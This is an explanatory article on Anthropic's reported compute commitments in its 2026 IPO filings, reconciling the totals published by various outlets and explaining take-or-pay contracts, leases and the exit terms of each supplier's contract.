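# Anthropic's reported $750 billion in future computing costs and the gap between its revenue and its spending

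## What did The Wall Street Journal report, and what do the terms mean?

On October 20, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, could spend up to $750 billion on compute in the coming years. Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. The newspaper had seen a new draft of Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. In the draft, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the loss came from an accounting charge rather than cash spending.

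### What the $750 billion contained

The largest part was about $450 billion of cloud agreements, under which Anthropic rents computing capacity over the next seven to ten years. Most of these agreements are non-cancelable, according to a summary of the Journal's story published a day later (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*). This means Anthropic cannot end them early except in narrow cases, such as a breach by the supplier. Google Cloud accounts for $111 billion, Amazon Web Services for $110 billion and Microsoft for $31 billion, together $252 billion, or a little over half of the cloud total.

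The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down the rest of the costs. Up to $86 billion goes on Nvidia chips rented from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and a remainder goes to other cloud suppliers. Leases of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom add more than $160 billion and bring the total above $600 billion. Deals still under negotiation could add as much as $150 billion, about a fifth of the $750 billion headline figure.

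The Journal's headline was "Anthropic S-1 Shows Red-Hot Growth, Risks and Massive Computing Costs". Bloomberg and others put the $750 billion in their headlines when they picked up the story. Anadolu Ajansı's *WSJ* (2026), an account by the Turkish state news agency, distinguishes the roughly $450 billion that Anthropic has to pay for cloud deals from the $750 billion it could spend. EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026) describes the estimate as "not a finalized spending plan". The $750 billion includes contracts, some of them with exits, and talks that might fail, so it is not a budget, which is an amount that managers have decided to spend in a set period.

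The bill could also exceed $750 billion, despite the words "up to". Reuters had reported in September, in a story KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, that the Google and Amazon sums are minimums. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it pays the difference, and if it uses more, the bill could rise above the minimum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the later public version of the filing, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that Anthropic would need more.

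The revenue and net loss reported in October are better supported than the $750 billion in future spending. Anthropic published the revenue and loss on October 26, as reported in Katz (2026), *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). The $750 billion figure came only from the Journal's reading of a draft that the public could not yet see, and Bloomberg cited the Journal for it. Reuters also reviewed the draft. Its October 20 story, which ran as KSL's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026), gave the same net loss but reported future spending commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade and did not mention $750 billion.

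### Why Anthropic needs so much compute

Anthropic sells access to its AI model, Claude. Businesses, programmers and private users pay to have Claude write, analyse documents or carry out longer tasks. One of the company's most popular products is Claude Code, an assistant that developers use to write software.

Anthropic pays for compute both to train its models and to run them. To train a model, engineers run an enormous quantity of text and other data through many thousands of chips and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its output improves. This can take months, and the company has to pay for it before the model earns anything. Using ordinary software one more time costs almost nothing, but every answer from Claude requires new calculations on expensive chips. The cost of running the model therefore grows with the number of customers and the length of their tasks.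 A coding task that the model runs for an hour takes far more computing than a short chat reply.

Anthropic wrote in its public S-1 that its work on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense. In August, unnamed people told Bloomberg News that Anthropic and its rivals were grappling with the very high cost of building more advanced systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This spending rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion spent in all of 2025.

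Anthropic rents most of this capacity. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 it added a series of deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX. The suppliers use different chips, so Anthropic has built software to decide which work runs on which chips. The arrangement is awkward because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. Citing the October draft, Parekh adds that Anthropic had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips and dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

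### Four kinds of spending

Renting computing power by the hour, leasing a building full of chips and signing a ten-year contract all appear in headlines as "spending", but they affect a company's accounts quite differently. A small invented example shows how.

Suppose a firm sells weather forecasts to farmers and takes in $200,000 a year. It buys a computer for $50,000. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent to buy or build something that will last for years. The firm pays the full price at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use the computer. If it expects the computer to last five years, it subtracts $10,000 a year from its profit.

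In March the firm needs extra computing time, so it rents some from a cloud company by the hour and pays $3,000. This is an operating cost, so all of it counts against March's profit. If the farmers stop calling in April, the firm stops renting.

Next it takes a lease. A finance company buys a second machine and lets the firm use it for five years at $1,000 a month. The firm never owns this machine, yet it owes $60,000 over the five years and cannot simply hand the machine back. Under US accounting rules it therefore records a debt on the day it gets the use of the machine. The debt is smaller than $60,000 because part of each payment is interest; at an interest rate of 6% it comes to about $52,000. (The same lease can honestly appear in print as $60,000 or as $52,000, which is worth remembering when the sums run to hundreds of billions.)

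Finally, the firm signs a contract to buy at least $40,000 of cloud service a year for ten years, starting next January. This is a commitment not yet due, because the firm has promised $400,000 but paid nothing. The contract doesn't change this year's profit, and the $400,000 does not normally count among the firm's debts, though it would appear in the notes to the accounts. From January on, the $40,000 a year becomes an ordinary operating cost. If the contract is take-or-pay, the firm owes that minimum even in a year when it uses only $25,000 of service.

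Most of Anthropic's $750 billion resembles this last contract. The $450 billion of cloud agreements is largely future payments for services Anthropic has not yet received. More than $160 billion is for leasing TPUs. The $150 billion under negotiation was not a commitment in October. The only money Anthropic had already spent was the nearly $9 billion for the first half of 2026.

Little of Anthropic's own spending is capex in the strict sense, because other companies buy most of the equipment it uses. If Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the purchase is capex for Amazon and the rent is an operating cost for Anthropic, so adding the two together counts the chip twice.

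### Ten years of payments against six months of revenue

The forecasting firm has promised to pay $400,000, twice its annual revenue, but only $40,000 is due each year. That is a fifth of its revenue, and the firm can afford it if its other costs are modest. The greater danger is a later fall in revenue. If revenue dropped to $50,000 in the sixth year, the firm would still owe $40,000 that year and every year through the tenth.

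Anthropic's $750 billion in future computing costs covers many years and includes unsigned deals, while its $16.3 billion in revenue covers six months, so dividing one by the other, which gives 46, greatly overstates the gap. A fairer comparison uses yearly figures. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the $450 billion of cloud agreements comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Revenue at the pace of the first half would be $32.6 billion a year. The cloud bill would then be 1.4 to 2 times revenue, which is still a serious gap, before counting the chip leases, salaries and everything else.

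This comparison was already out of date when the Journal published. On October 14 Anthropic had told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the entire first half. Four quarters like that would bring in about $67 billion, slightly above the top of the range for the cloud bill. When revenue changes this fast, a ratio of costs to revenue means little unless it states which months the revenue covers.

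Spreading the total evenly across years is only a simplification, because the payments will probably be uneven. According to the September Reuters story, the Google commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and the Amazon commitment from May 2026 to April 2036. The totals are nearly the same, $111 billion and $110 billion, but the Google contract averages about $15 billion a year and the Amazon contract $11 billion. Forlini reports, citing the public S-1, that another group of capacity agreements, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, begins only between 2028 and 2031. The total alone doesn't show which years will be hardest.

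The large total is a risk even when divided by ten, because contracts fix most of the payments in advance and Anthropic's revenue in 2030 is a forecast.

### From confidential draft to listing

The figures changed with each version of the prospectus, so each figure needs a date. US rules let a company submit its S-1 confidentially so that SEC staff can review it before the public does. The company must publish it at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings at which it markets the shares to investors. It can still amend the document after publication. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard caution that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

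- June 1, 2026: Anthropic submits a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence. In its public notice Anthropic writes that it has not yet set the number of shares or the price. Fortune (2026) reports that a recent funding round valued the company at $965 billion.
- September 29: the contents of a draft reach the press for the first time, through Reuters and through Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Reuters gives the commitments as at least $518 billion.
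- October 20: The Wall Street Journal reports on a newer draft, with the possible total of $750 billion.
- October 26: Anthropic publishes the S-1, 318 pages long, and applies to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT.
- November 2: Anthropic files an amended version.
- November 18: Anthropic sets the price of the shares.
- November 19: the shares begin trading.

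## Why do the published totals run from $518 billion to $895 billion?

The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing and enlarging contracts through the autumn of 2026, and because people who read its prospectus added up different parts of it. For most of that time, there was no official total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic wrote in its public S-1 of October 26 that its committed spending was "more than" an amount it left blank. Anthropic filled in the amount a week later, as $895.4 billion.

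Before the official totals came out, readers calculated their own. Fortune alone published three different totals in less than a day, all from the same document. Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reached $630 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describe the November amendments, which gave the official totals.

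| Date (2026) | Document | Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Confidential draft, in KSL | At least $518 billion | Contracts with six suppliers | Nscale, Lambda and every other supplier |
| October 20 | Newer draft, in Dina | Up to $750 billion | More than $600 billion agreed, about $150 billion under negotiation | Most data-centre and power contracts, to judge by the breakdown |
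| October 26 | Public S-1, in Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, $125–150 billion of later capacity | Possibly SpaceX and Anthropic Direct |
| October 26 | Public S-1, in Kahn | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion with chip leases | Six cloud suppliers, then chip leases | Most data-centre and power contracts, to judge by the breakdown |
| October 27 | Public S-1, in Tully | $630 billion | Seven large cloud and equipment contracts | Smaller contracts, and probably the later capacity |
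| October 28 | Public S-1, in Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | Compute commitments | Hard to tell from a rounded figure |
| November 2 | First amendment, in Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including leases not yet begun and deals signed after September 30 | $150–175 billion of compute with no fixed price |
| November 10 | Later amendment, in EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | The same kinds of obligation, updated | Presumably the same kind of estimate |

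### September 29: six suppliers

The $518 billion in the September draft is a plain sum. According to the Reuters story on KSL, Anthropic listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom. It also expected to pay up to $84.5 billion to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and more than $20 billion for capacity from the chip maker AMD. With AMD at $20 billion, the six come to $518.2 billion. (Later accounts of the prospectus call Musk's company SpaceX or SpaceXAI, but the supplier is the same.)

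Reuters also reported that about 80% of the money was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the total, so the percentage almost certainly refers to those four.

Describing the total as "at least" $518 billion is a little misleading. The amounts for Google and Amazon are minimums, but the amount for xAI is a maximum, and Anthropic could cancel most of it at short notice. The total is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what Anthropic could pay. Without xAI, it falls to $433.7 billion.

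The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* has almost the same number in its headline. But it covers deals made within 11 months, so its reporter and Reuters may not have counted the same contracts.

### October 20: signed contracts plus talks

Three weeks later the Journal's total was $232 billion higher. About $150 billion of the increase, nearly two thirds, came from deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Agreed deals grew from $518 billion to a little over $600 billion.

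The cloud agreements total roughly $450 billion. Of that, $252 billion is for the three hyperscalers (Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which run cloud computing at the largest scale) and $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda. The remaining $112 billion or so is for suppliers that the early reports did not name.

Most of that $112 billion is probably SpaceX. Kahn, reading the public S-1 a week later, lists six cloud suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. Of the $475 billion in his count, at least $389.9 billion goes to the four largest. Rijo gives $114.5 billion for Google in that version, Forlini gives up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, and Amazon's figure is $110 billion in both the September draft and the November amendment. Subtracting all three from $389.9 billion leaves $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026)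 gives the same Microsoft figure from the November 2 amendment, which supports this breakdown.

It also fits the October draft. The unexplained $112 billion falls between SpaceX's maximum in September, $84.5 billion, and its maximum on October 26, $120.5 billion. The remaining $85 billion in Kahn's count nearly matches the $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda.

The cloud agreements ($450 billion), the chip leases (a little over $160 billion) and the talks ($150 billion) should bring the October total to about $760 billion. The Journal's $750 billion is therefore a rounded figure, and the breakdown leaves no room for any other large item, such as building leases or power contracts.

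The press reports from October 20 do not name the other side in the $150 billion negotiations. However, Anthropic described $125 billion to $150 billion of future capacity on Google's TPUs in its public S-1, and since the top of that range matches the amount under negotiation, this is probably the same deal. If so, the talks led to some form of agreement within six days, since Forlini writes that Anthropic had "signed up" for this capacity. Anthropic nevertheless gave the amount as an estimate and, as Global Data Center Hub notes, left it out of its table of commitments.

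### October 26: one filing, several sums

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of agreements with various providers and the $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. The addition is correct, but Forlini wrongly describes the $417 billion as a single deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025.

Anthropic's own figures for that day rule this out. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Even if the two did not overlap, they would total $104.8 billion, a quarter of the supposed deal. The signing dates are also evidence against it. Anthropic signed the Google contract in March 2026 and the Amazon contract in April, by Sean's account, and those two alone are worth more than $220 billion.

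Anthropic's most recent audited financial year ended on December 31, 2025. Companies attach a note to their yearly accounts about important events after the closing date, including large new contracts. The most likely explanation is that the $417 billion comes from such a note and covers many agreements that Anthropic signed after that date. Anthropic took on most of the spending commitments in 2026, while its revenue was growing very fast, whereas Forlini's reading implies that most of the spending was fixed before the year began.

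Tully instead added up seven contracts that Anthropic lists under infrastructure services and equipment leases, and got $630 billion. The seven are probably the contracts with the six cloud suppliers and Broadcom, because Kahn's $475 billion plus the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases from the September draft comes to $636 billion, which is close to Tully's total. The "$441 billion asterisk" in his headline is the 70% of that $630 billion that he classes as non-cancelable.

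Kahn's larger figure, up to $750 billion including chip leases, is harder to reconstruct. It may repeat the Journal's number, but one combination of figures from the public S-1 adds up to $750.2 billion: $475 billion of cloud contracts, $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct and the upper estimate of $150 billion for later TPU capacity.

Forlini describes the $125.2 billion as rent over a five-year lease, excluding interest. The Broadcom equipment leases also run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub, and they total $161.2 billion in the September draft. The two figures could describe the same lease, one with interest and one without, like the $60,000 and $52,000 for the forecasting firm's second machine. With equal monthly payments, the difference would imply an interest rate of a little over 10% a year, which is high but possible. This match is inferred from the numbers,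 and the leases could also be separate, but adding both figures to one total risks counting the same chips twice.

At least two calculations could produce Mowshowitz's "roughly $800 billion." One adds SpaceX's $120.5 billion and the $125.2 billion of rent to Forlini's range, which gives $788 billion to $813 billion. This works only if the $417 billion includes neither amount, which is uncertain because Anthropic began signing with SpaceX in May.

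The other way uses Anthropic's own accounting measures, which Global Data Center Hub sets out:

- On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments.
- On the same day it had about $321.4 billion of leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun.
- After June 30, new or amended agreements added about $245 billion of minimum obligations.

These three figures add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns against adding them because they overlap. For example, an agreement that Anthropic signed in May and rewrote in August might be counted in both the June figures and the later ones. The true total is therefore lower than $832 billion, which would be consistent with Mowshowitz's estimate.

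Readers calculated totals ranging from $475 billion to more than $800 billion from the October 26 filing alone, although no contract had changed. That spread of more than $300 billion is nearly as large as the rise from the September total to the November one.

### November 2: Anthropic's own total

The $895.4 billion figure is the first total Anthropic itself published. It covers purchase commitments and leases as of September 30, deals signed after that date, and leases that have not yet begun. Almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, rounds it to "nearly US$900 billion" in spending commitments.

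Google's share had risen again, to $121.3 billion. With Amazon at $110.0 billion and Microsoft at $44.9 billion, the three largest cloud companies accounted for $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total, down from almost half in the September draft. Most of the amount added over those five weeks therefore came from outside these three.

Even this total is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments under compute arrangements that have no fixed dollar amount. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that the final bill for these depends on how much capacity the suppliers make available, when they deliver it and on what terms. The Google TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 presumably makes up most of the estimate, since Sean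 still puts it at $125 billion to $150 billion in the amended filing. The remaining $25 billion or so could be for AMD's capacity, which Anthropic expected in September to cost more than $20 billion, but this too is a guess.

Including the estimate brings the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. Excluding those agreements lowers the total to $681.6 billion. A headline writer on November 2 could have defended $682 billion, $895 billion or "more than $1 trillion" from the same pages, provided the article explained which total it meant.

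### New contracts or wider counting?

The total rose by $377 billion between the September draft and the November amendment. Some of the increase is certainly new business, and later reports give figures for some individual suppliers that show how much.

| Supplier | September draft | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion (November 2) | $10.2 billion |
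| Amazon | $110 billion | $110.0 billion (November 2) | None |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion (November 2) | $13.5 billion |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion (October 26) | $36.0 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Not among the six suppliers | Up to $86 billion (October 20) | Up to $86 billion |
| Broadcom leases | $161.2 billion | More than $160 billion (October 20) | Little or none |
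| AMD | More than $20 billion | No separate figure | Unknown |

The increases for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which total just under $60 billion, look like real growth because each is measured for the same supplier at two dates. Sean notes that Anthropic and Google kept amending their contract through October, and Forlini dates the SpaceX deals from May to October. The Microsoft contract's end date also moved from May to June 2033, which suggests a rewrite.

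It is less clear whether Nscale and Lambda are part of the rise. Anthropic may have signed with them after it wrote the September draft, or Reuters may have left them out of a list of the biggest partners. Even with their full $86 billion, the table accounts for only about $146 billion of the rise, leaving some $231 billion unexplained.

Part of this remainder must come from a broader count. By June 30, three months before the September draft became known, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. The only leases in the September total were Broadcom's, at $161.2 billion, which leaves a difference of about $160 billion. Because the accounting measures overlap, the cloud contracts that Reuters counted may include some of this difference, but it is hard to believe that they include all of it.

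Contract lengths also suggest why the totals differ. None of the dated contracts in the September story runs beyond April 2036, when the Amazon agreement ends. But Anthropic's purchase commitments on June 30 already had terms of up to 20 years, and the November total includes payments as late as 2045. Global Data Center Hub attributes the 20-year terms to certain power and data-centre arrangements. At least some of these arrangements existed before September 29 and were missing from the $518 billion total.

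However, Anthropic also added $245 billion of minimum obligations after June 30. These come from new or amended agreements, so they count as new business, but it is unknown how many of the agreements came before the September draft. If all of them came after it, they would explain about 65% of the rise. The rest would have to come from deals made in the last days of October or from contracts that the September total had omitted.

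Both causes contributed to the increase, but the published reports do not show how much each contributed. New or larger contracts account for at least the roughly $60 billion at Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Explaining the rest would require a list of contracts with the date and value of each, which the published totals do not include. The rise from $518 billion to $895 billion is therefore poor evidence of how fast Anthropic was taking on obligations in those five weeks.

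It is safer to compare figures that use the same measure. Purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and leases not yet begun grew more than sixfold, from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Growth looks far slower after November 2. The total rose by $5.5 billion in eight days, to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, which EconoTimes treats as comparable with the earlier one.

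## Which payments are fixed, and which contracts can Anthropic leave?

The exit terms of each contract determine how much of the $900.9 billion Anthropic would still owe in a bad year. Its contracts with Google and Amazon run to 2033 and 2036, and Anthropic can end them early only if the supplier breaches them. It could be out of its SpaceX contracts sooner, by the end of May 2027.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an unofficial count that draws on the November 10 amendment, puts Anthropic's signed compute contracts at $671.5 billion, excluding data-centre leases. Of this, $441.7 billion is non-cancelable and $218 billion is partly cancelable. Four suppliers account for nearly all of the non-cancelable amount, since the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft ($276.2 billion) and the Broadcom leases ($161.2 billion) total $437.4 billion. SpaceX,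 at up to $120.5 billion, probably accounts for more than half of the partly cancelable amount.

| Supplier | What Anthropic receives | Dates | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
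| Microsoft | Cloud capacity, delivered in blocks | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or block by block if Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom | TPUs on lease, about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| AMD | AMD chips | No dates reported | No terms reported |

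### Google and Amazon: a minimum bill

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that both contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must make up any shortfall.

The forecasting firm from the earlier example promised to buy at least $40,000 of cloud service a year. Suppose its business does well for two years and then shrinks:

| Year | Service used | Charge for the unused minimum | Total bill |
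|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $44,000 | $0 | $44,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

In year 3 the firm uses half as much service as in year 1, but its bill falls by only a fifth, so it pays $1.60 for the same amount of computing that cost $1 in year 1.

What the firm pays also depends on the period over which the supplier measures the minimum. Over the four years, the firm uses $149,000 of service and pays $174,000. If the contract had set a single minimum of $160,000 for all four years, the busy early years would have counted towards it, and the firm would have paid $160,000. Some take-or-pay contracts, especially for natural gas, also let the buyer take in a later year what it paid for but did not use.

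It is unclear which version Anthropic signed. The press accounts give a total and two dates for each contract, but no yearly schedule. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that certain adjustments and exceptions apply to the shortfall payments. These might include a right to defer, but Anthropic has not specified them. Investors can't look them up in the contracts either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the October S-1. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but Rijo lists no cloud service contract. In the commercial agreements it did file, Anthropic blacked out many key terms, including the price of a group of chips.

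Anthropic might also be able to recover some of its costs in a bad year by reselling spare capacity. Data-centre tenants often resell leased capacity as a cloud service, according to AIStockWire. The published accounts of Anthropic's contracts mention neither a right to resell nor a ban on it. Even with such a right, Anthropic would probably get a poor price, because demand for AI chips generally might well fall at the same time as demand for Claude. It could instead use the idle machines to train new models, but that would bring in no money at first.

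Amazon will supply up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3, two generations of its own AI chip, according to a profile of Anthropic on inter.capital, an investment firm's website. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The $110 billion minimum is set in dollars rather than chips, so the amount of computing it buys depends on Amazon's prices over the ten years. It is not public whether the contract fixes those prices.

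Google's minimum does not cover the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which still has no fixed price. Zinner notes that Google is only one of the providers of that capacity, and the bill also depends on how the suppliers deploy it and whether certain conditions are met.

Most of Anthropic's customers are not bound by similar contracts. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, Kahn reports, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in services that customers had contracted for but it had not yet delivered. That is less than 3% of the $441.7 billion in payments it cannot cancel, though the customer contracts presumably run for far fewer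 years.

### Microsoft: an exit if the capacity is late

Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, but the minimum payments begin only in November 2026.

As with Google and Amazon, Anthropic owes Microsoft the minimum regardless of use and can end the whole contract only after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to repair. But Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks, or tranches, and Anthropic has the extra right to cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered.

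This right could prove useful because, as Sean reports, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It is not known whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic. If it was, and if demand for Claude had weakened by then, Anthropic could cancel the late tranches and presumably owe less than the full $44.9 billion. If demand was strong, Anthropic would more likely wait, since it would need the chips.

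The same problem limits the value of every clause that lets Anthropic leave if a supplier breaches the contract. Anthropic would want to leave in a slump, when it has too much capacity, but suppliers should have little trouble delivering then. They are most likely to breach in a shortage, when Anthropic would need the capacity most. The clauses therefore protect Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't receive, but they do little to help if its revenue falls.

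A non-cancelable contract can change if both sides agree. The published changes to the cloud minimums have all been increases so far, and no one knows how the suppliers would respond to a request for a reduction. They might rather accept a smaller payment than have Anthropic default. Zinner points out that a supplier's contractual right to the money does not guarantee that Anthropic will have it.

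### Broadcom and Anthropic Direct

A cloud company sells chips, a building, electricity and staff as a package. Forlini explains that under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the computing equipment separately, while its partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to make up a growing share of its compute investments and to bring "long-term economic advantages".

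Part of the attraction of leasing directly is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Cost is presumably another reason, since the price of a cloud service includes the supplier's profit and some compensation for the risk that machines will stand idle. Anthropic could save that money by leasing directly, but it would bear more of the risk itself.

Forlini dates the first of these agreements to around September 30, 2026, but at least the largest is earlier. Rijo reports that the financing agreement covering Broadcom's chip rent took effect on March 31, and Reuters had already described the chip lease from the September draft.

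The $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct and the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases are probably the same obligation. In an October 1 story carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, Reuters described the $125.2 billion as a five-year lease of TPU capacity and reported that Broadcom's loan could cover about a third of it. Under the loan agreement, Anthropic can use the money only for rent it owes Broadcom, so the $125.2 billion is almost certainly rent on Broadcom's equipment. The $161.2 billion probably includes interest.

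Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except in a default, and a default on them has harsher consequences than a missed minimum at Google. Anthropic warned that certain failures to pay or perform could make a substantial portion of the lease obligations due immediately. It might also then be unable to draw on Broadcom's loan. Suppose the forecasting firm cannot make a $1,000 monthly payment on its leased computer with three years left. Under a clause like this, it might immediately owe most of the remaining $36,000.

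The equipment is TPUs, which Broadcom develops with Google. According to inter.capital, Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity between 2027 and 2031. The lease presumably covers most or all of it.

The other half of Anthropic Direct, the buildings and the power, involves longer commitments. The 20-year power arrangements last four times as long as the chip leases, Global Data Center Hub notes. Long contracts make sense for the partners, who have to build substations and halls that last for decades. But when the first chip lease ends, Anthropic could still owe up to 15 years of payments for electricity and space, and it would need new chips that it has not yet agreed to pay for.

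Many of the building leases are less certain than the chip leases. By September 30, Anthropic had signed leases worth an estimated $451.2 billion that had not yet begun, a total that appears to include both chips and buildings. One side or the other can terminate some of these leases, AIStockWire notes, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining permits or financing. If a landlord fails to get a permit, Anthropic might not owe rent on that building, but it would still be bound by the lease on the chips meant to go inside.

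### SpaceX: a large contract with a short exit

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which drew on SpaceX's share prospectus. By October 26 the maximum total under the agreement had risen to $120.5 billion. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

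*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings, shows that the exit terms changed along with the price. In June the contract covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at two sites, and either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. In October the notice period was still 90 days, but the earliest date for giving notice had moved to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese news brief, lists the same prices and 90-day notice period in the November 10 amendment.

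Anthropic is therefore committed to paying much less than $120.5 billion. If it gives notice as early as possible, one agreement ends around the beginning of April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month from December through May, it would pay $18.6 billion, about 15% of the maximum, on top of the bills for the months before December. Under the June terms, the same calculation gives six months at no more than $1.25 billion a month, or $7.5 billion, which is less than half as much.

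In a slump, Anthropic would probably drop the SpaceX contract before any other large one. At full delivery, SpaceX will cost about $37 billion a year. By Sean's arithmetic, the minimums at Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. Anthropic could cancel SpaceX and move the work to chips it has to pay for anyway, using the software that already spreads its work across different chips. But a program that runs well on Nvidia chips may need changes before it runs well on a TPU or a Trainium chip.

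SpaceX can leave on the same terms as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. On June 1 its lawyers told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts.

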